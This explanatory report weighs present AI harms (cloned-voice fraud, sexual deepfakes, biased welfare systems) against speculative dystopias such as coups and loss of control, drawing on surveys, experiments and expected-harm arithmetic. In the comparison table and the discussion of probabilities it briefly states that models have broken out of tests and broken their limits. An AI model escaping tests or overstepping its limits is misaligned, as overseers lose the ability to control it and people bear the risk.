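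The $893 million is a poor measure of the damage AI does. It covers only complaints that mentioned AI, and many victims never learn that the voice on the phone was a clone. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Other victims are too embarrassed to report the crime. But the figure also includes money that some victims would have lost to an ordinary fraudster anyway.

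The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud much higher, at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation probably got this figure by scaling up the $893 million reported to the FBI. It estimates that all online crime costs about 7.1 times what people report to the FBI, and 7.1 times $893 million is $6.3 billion. The higher figure therefore seems to assume that AI fraud is as underreported as other online crime, which nobody has established.

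### Sexual deepfakes and the 96% figure

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2026 assessment that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, a figure many others repeat. It comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, who counted videos for the security company Deeptrace in June and July 2019. Of the 14,678 they found, 13,254 were on websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, which together make up 96%.

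The method was better at finding pornographic deepfakes than other kinds. The researchers looked for pornographic deepfake sites and counted the videos on them. On YouTube, a keyword search returned too many videos *about* deepfakes, so they concentrated on channels that mostly published deepfakes. They would have missed a fake political speech on an ordinary channel. They also searched only the English-language internet.

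Seven years later, anyone can make a fake video in minutes. The pornographic share of deepfakes has probably fallen, but the harm may still have grown. If pornographic deepfakes had become ten times as common since 2019 and all other deepfakes a thousand times as common, the pornographic share would be only 18%, but there would be ten times as many victims or ten times as many videos of the same victims.

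In a 2019 audit, all the people in the pornographic deepfakes analysed were women, compared with 39% in other deepfakes on YouTube, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Nearly all the women in the pornographic videos were actresses and musicians. The victims now include schoolgirls, whose classmates use "nudify" apps on ordinary photographs of them.

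Surveys give a better idea of how many people this affects. Bengio and colleagues cite one, published in 2024, in which 2.2% of more than 16,000 respondents in ten countries said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. In a country with 50 million adults, that rate would mean 1.1 million victims. But the 2.2% represents only about 350 people, some of whom may have been wrong about how the images were made. Other victims don't know the images exist. In another 2024 study, 15% of British adults said they had seen pornographic deepfakes.

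Better detection would do little for people depicted in fake sexual images. A fake recording of a politician loses most of its effect once people know it is fake, but a fake sexual image can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Discrimination and wrongful decisions

Discrimination by AI is harder to count, because the victims often cannot see it. Suppose a benefits office uses a system that wrongly flags 6% of honest applicants from one ethnic group as fraudsters and 3% of those from another. An applicant who is refused sees only their own refusal. To find the pattern, somebody needs to know each applicant's ethnic group and whether they were honest, and few offices collect both or let outsiders examine the data.

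The best evidence therefore comes from tests of individual systems, such as the test that led Amsterdam to drop its welfare-fraud model. The city also compared the model with its existing process. Such comparisons are essential because human officials discriminate too, and a biased system may still be fairer than the people it replaces.

Australia's "Robodebt" programme, which ended in 2019, demanded repayments from welfare recipients based on the assumption that they earned their yearly income evenly across the year. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The programme calculated debts with simple arithmetic and no AI in the modern sense, so the case is little evidence of how accurate today's models are. But it supports Wiener's point that a bureaucracy can do this kind of harm with very crude machines.

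### Five ways to compare them

| Harm or scenario | Evidence | People affected | Severity | Can people undo it? | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Complaints to the police | At least tens of thousands a year in the United States | Lost money, sometimes life savings | Sometimes | Everyone; older people lose most |
| Sexual deepfakes | Surveys and many cases | 2.2% of people in one survey | Humiliation, blackmail, abuse | Rarely, because copies remain | Mostly women and girls |
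| Discrimination and wrongful decisions | Audits and court rulings | Hundreds of thousands in one scheme | Lost income, work or liberty | Often, but late | Often poor people and minorities |
| Mass manipulation | Strong in experiments, weak outside them | Unknown | From one changed opinion to a stolen election | Opinions mostly drift back; an election result does not | Voters |
| Repression with AI | Observed in several countries | Whole populations in places such as Xinjiang | Detention and fear | Yes, if the regime falls or changes | Dissidents and minorities |
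| AI-enabled coup | Forecast | A country or more | Loss of political freedom | With great difficulty | Everyone outside the ruling group |
| Loss of control | Small incidents in tests; a takeover is a forecast | Possibly everyone | Up to extinction | Perhaps never | Everyone |
| Gradual disempowerment | Forecast | Most people | Loss of influence, possibly poverty | Less easily each year | People who live on wages |

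AI is already used for repression, and the forecast is only that this repression could become permanent. Power concentration is also partly a present harm, since a few companies already own most of the computing power.

For the other scenarios, the present harms are much better documented, but the dystopias would be worse and harder to reverse. That difficulty is the best reason to act early on dangers that may never happen. After a wave of fraud, banks can change their procedures and the police can catch some of the criminals. After a successful coup by someone who no longer needed human soldiers, people might not be able to regain control.

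The best argument for starting with present harms is that the people who suffer them can do little about them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists, who considered users and the general public the most exposed to nearly every AI risk. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. A company has little reason to prevent harms such as pornographic deepfakes if it loses nothing when they occur.

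*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the fear of extinction reflects the priorities of wealthy countries, and that the immediate effects of AI, such as disinformation, would do more damage in poorer ones. This is a good reason to ask whose losses people count when they rank AI's harms, but a weaker reason to dismiss the larger dangers, because poor countries would not escape a catastrophe and would have the least say in preventing it.

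### When does a small chance outweigh a certain harm?

One way to compare a certain harm with an uncertain one is to calculate the expected harm of each, which is its size multiplied by its probability.

Suppose that AI seriously harms a million people a year, or ten million over ten years, and that a catastrophe in the same period would harm a billion.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected number of people harmed by it | Comparison with ten million harmed for certain |
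|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 million | Present harms are ten times larger |
| 1% | 10 million | Equal |
| 10% | 100 million | The catastrophe is ten times larger |

If *N* is the number of people harmed and *s* is how badly each of them suffers, the catastrophe is the larger expected harm when its probability *p* satisfies

p > (N_present × s_present) / (N_catastrophe × s_catastrophe)

If every victim suffers equally, a 1% chance of the catastrophe carries the same expected suffering as the harms AI already causes. If each victim of the catastrophe suffered ten times as much, a 0.1% chance would carry the same expected suffering as those harms.

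Spending money on the smaller of two expected harms can do more good if the money would prevent a larger share of it. Suppose that present harms affect 10 million people, that a 5% chance of catastrophe carries an expected harm of 50 million, and that a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would prevent a tenth of the present harms, sparing a million people. The second would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4.95%, sparing half a million on average, so the first is the better choice. If the second programme cut the chance to 4.5%, it would spare five million on average and would be the better choice.

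One objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The average answer for the centralisation of power was 18%. The researchers note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030. In the example above, the catastrophe would matter more than present harms at the experts' figure, but less at the forecasters' figures.

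Much of this gap comes from different definitions. The tournaments asked about disasters on the scale of 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The Consumer Federation estimates that ordinary online crime in the United States already costs more than $100 billion a year, so an event could count as a catastrophe in this survey without resembling a dystopia. Even if the definitions were identical, there would be no past cases to show which group was right.

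Defenders of the method reply that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that ignores a catastrophe because its probability is unknown is in effect guessing that the probability is close to zero. It also doesn't need an exact figure. In the first example, it only has to decide whether the chance is above 1%. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, makes the related point in its title that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

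This reply works only if something constrains the guesses. Anyone can invent a story in which eight billion people die, and it would need a probability of just 0.125% to match the ten million people harmed for certain. A scenario's probability should therefore be based on evidence for each of its steps. Loss of control has some such evidence, since models have broken out of tests, but a regime that lasts for a million years has almost none. The calculation is most useful for showing which guess a decision depends on, not for proving that one danger outranks all others.

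### Do catastrophic warnings distract people?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential critique of language models, responded in a public statement. They argued that the letter focused on imaginary future dangers and ignored the harm that companies were already doing, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in the hands of a few people.

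So the critics' list of present harms included one of today's main dystopian fears from the start. They disagreed with the letter mostly about whom to blame. They saw companies gaining power through ordinary business decisions, while the letter warned that machines might take it.

Gebru also called talk of AI as a threat to humanity's existence a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that policy should rest on relevant research, and that too much of this research came from corporate laboratories or academics with industry money. These are fair warnings about financial motives, but a danger can be real even if companies profit from it.

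Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in the United Kingdom:

1. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival.
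2. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.
3. Everyone then rated the different outcomes. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause them, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms stayed high. In every group of the last and largest experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes and would be about equally serious if they happened.

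One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third experiment. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would be likely to pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

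The study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not distract people from present harms. But it measured opinions immediately after a single reading, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. It also did not examine the stories editors print, the research that foundations fund or the issues parliaments debate.

Critics no longer agree that these fears distract people from harms AI already causes. After the study came out, Arvind Narayanan, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also did not think advocates of the two causes had crowded each other out of policy. Others now apply the argument to institutions rather than individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), a review, cites Domínguez Hernández and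 colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

### Money and lawmakers' time

The available evidence on funding, mainly from 2023, suggests that warnings of extinction did not take money away from work on AI's present harms when they first became front-page news that year. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. Gebru's research institute also received more per year than before. In November ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

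This rules out a sudden collapse, but these groups might have received even more without the warnings. Foundations also often take a year or longer to change their priorities.

Policymakers have differed in how much attention they give to present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee urged policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears, which it considered exaggerated, distract them from more immediate problems. But at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers reasoned that other bodies were already working on those subjects.

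Bengio and colleagues now leave bias to the United Nations panel because of the same division of labour. This is reasonable if the panel does the work, but until its full report appears, bias gets less scientific attention at this level than it did in 2025.

The most recent test of whether these fears distract from present harms comes from Europe. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the duties that protect people from unfair decisions by high-risk systems, but kept the duty to assess loss of control in force. Late technical standards and companies' complaints about the cost explain the delay better than distraction does. The same amendments banned sexual deepfake systems, so they added protection against one present harm while delaying it for another.

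### Which warnings move people to act?

Campaigners have tried to find out which fears about AI lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which would make them most and least likely to do something, such as sign a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes. Jobs came first, children second and the risk of human extinction last.

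The result suggests that people respond to what they can imagine happening to their own family, whether or not it has happened yet. The jobs theme did best even though the mass unemployment that people fear has not happened. Inequality, a present harm, was among the themes that did badly. The themes did not include fraud, discrimination, sexual deepfakes or a seizure of power.

The method forces people to choose, so it ranks the messages but doesn't show that any of them would get someone to sign anything. The researchers also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI. But their finding is somewhat more believable because they take extinction risk seriously and might have preferred a different answer.

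In their earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Yet respondents ranked AI as a much smaller problem than war, climate change or unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 77% of Americans feared people using AI to stir up political chaos and 71% feared permanent job losses.

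### What do experts fear most?

Saeri and colleagues ran the newest large survey of experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Each expert also chose the three risks that worried them most over the next five years.

| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
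| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The political fears received nearly twice that, but no single risk was chosen by a third of the experts. The list also includes both present and future harms, since influence operations and the concentration of computing power already exist.

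The experts thought that pragmatic, affordable measures would reduce the chance of catastrophic harm from centralised power from 18% to 11%. But the survey defines this risk to include unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality, so the 18% is not the chance of a coup. The panel also leans towards concern, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk tend to worry about it and each expert estimated probabilities only for risks in their own field. Most of the experts (79%) came from Europe or North America.

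In an older survey, from late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked more directly about manipulation and dictatorship. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered these questions, 79% thought that large-scale manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. They answered before most of the experiments on persuasion and all the campaigns run by AI agents. The results show that the worry is common among people who build AI, though they are not necessarily experts on dictatorship.

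### Which measures help with both?

Several measures would reduce present harms and make the dystopian scenarios less likely:

- **Limits on the sale of personal data.** Police can use location records to follow protesters, and fraudsters can use the same kind of data to choose a victim and imitate a relative.
- **Appeals to a person who can overturn the decision.** This helps an applicant whom a system has wrongly refused. It also means the office keeps staff who can decide cases without AI, which slows gradual disempowerment.
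- **Audits with access to training data.** Inspectors need much the same access to find out why a model disadvantages one group as they need to look for a secret loyalty, although the second search is far harder.
- **Compulsory reporting of incidents.** Most of what researchers know about harmful fakes comes from databases of individual cases. Better records would help the victims of fraud, and would also give earlier warning of models that break their limits.

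Other measures help with one concern but worsen the other. Models that anyone can download prevent a few companies from controlling all advanced AI, which makes a coup harder. But users can remove the safeguards from these models, including those that block sexual images of real people. Developers can reduce this problem by removing sexual material from the training data, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an emerging and effective way to make such images harder to produce.

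Efforts to trace fakes raise a similar problem. If companies kept a log of everything their models produced, investigators could check a suspicious video against it, but a government could also search the log for people who had made a satirical picture of the president. Watermarks, hidden signals that mark a file as AI-generated, are safer in this respect because they don't have to identify the user. However, skilled forgers can remove them.

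Some safeguards for present harms would do nothing about a seizure of power. A filter that blocks sexual images, for example, does not change who owns the data centres. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical fixes inside a model cannot resolve dangers that come from market structure, which call for competition policy, labour protection and changes in how institutions govern AI. This work needs economists and constitutional lawyers more than engineers who test chatbots, so it competes with work on present harms more for ministers' time than for staff.
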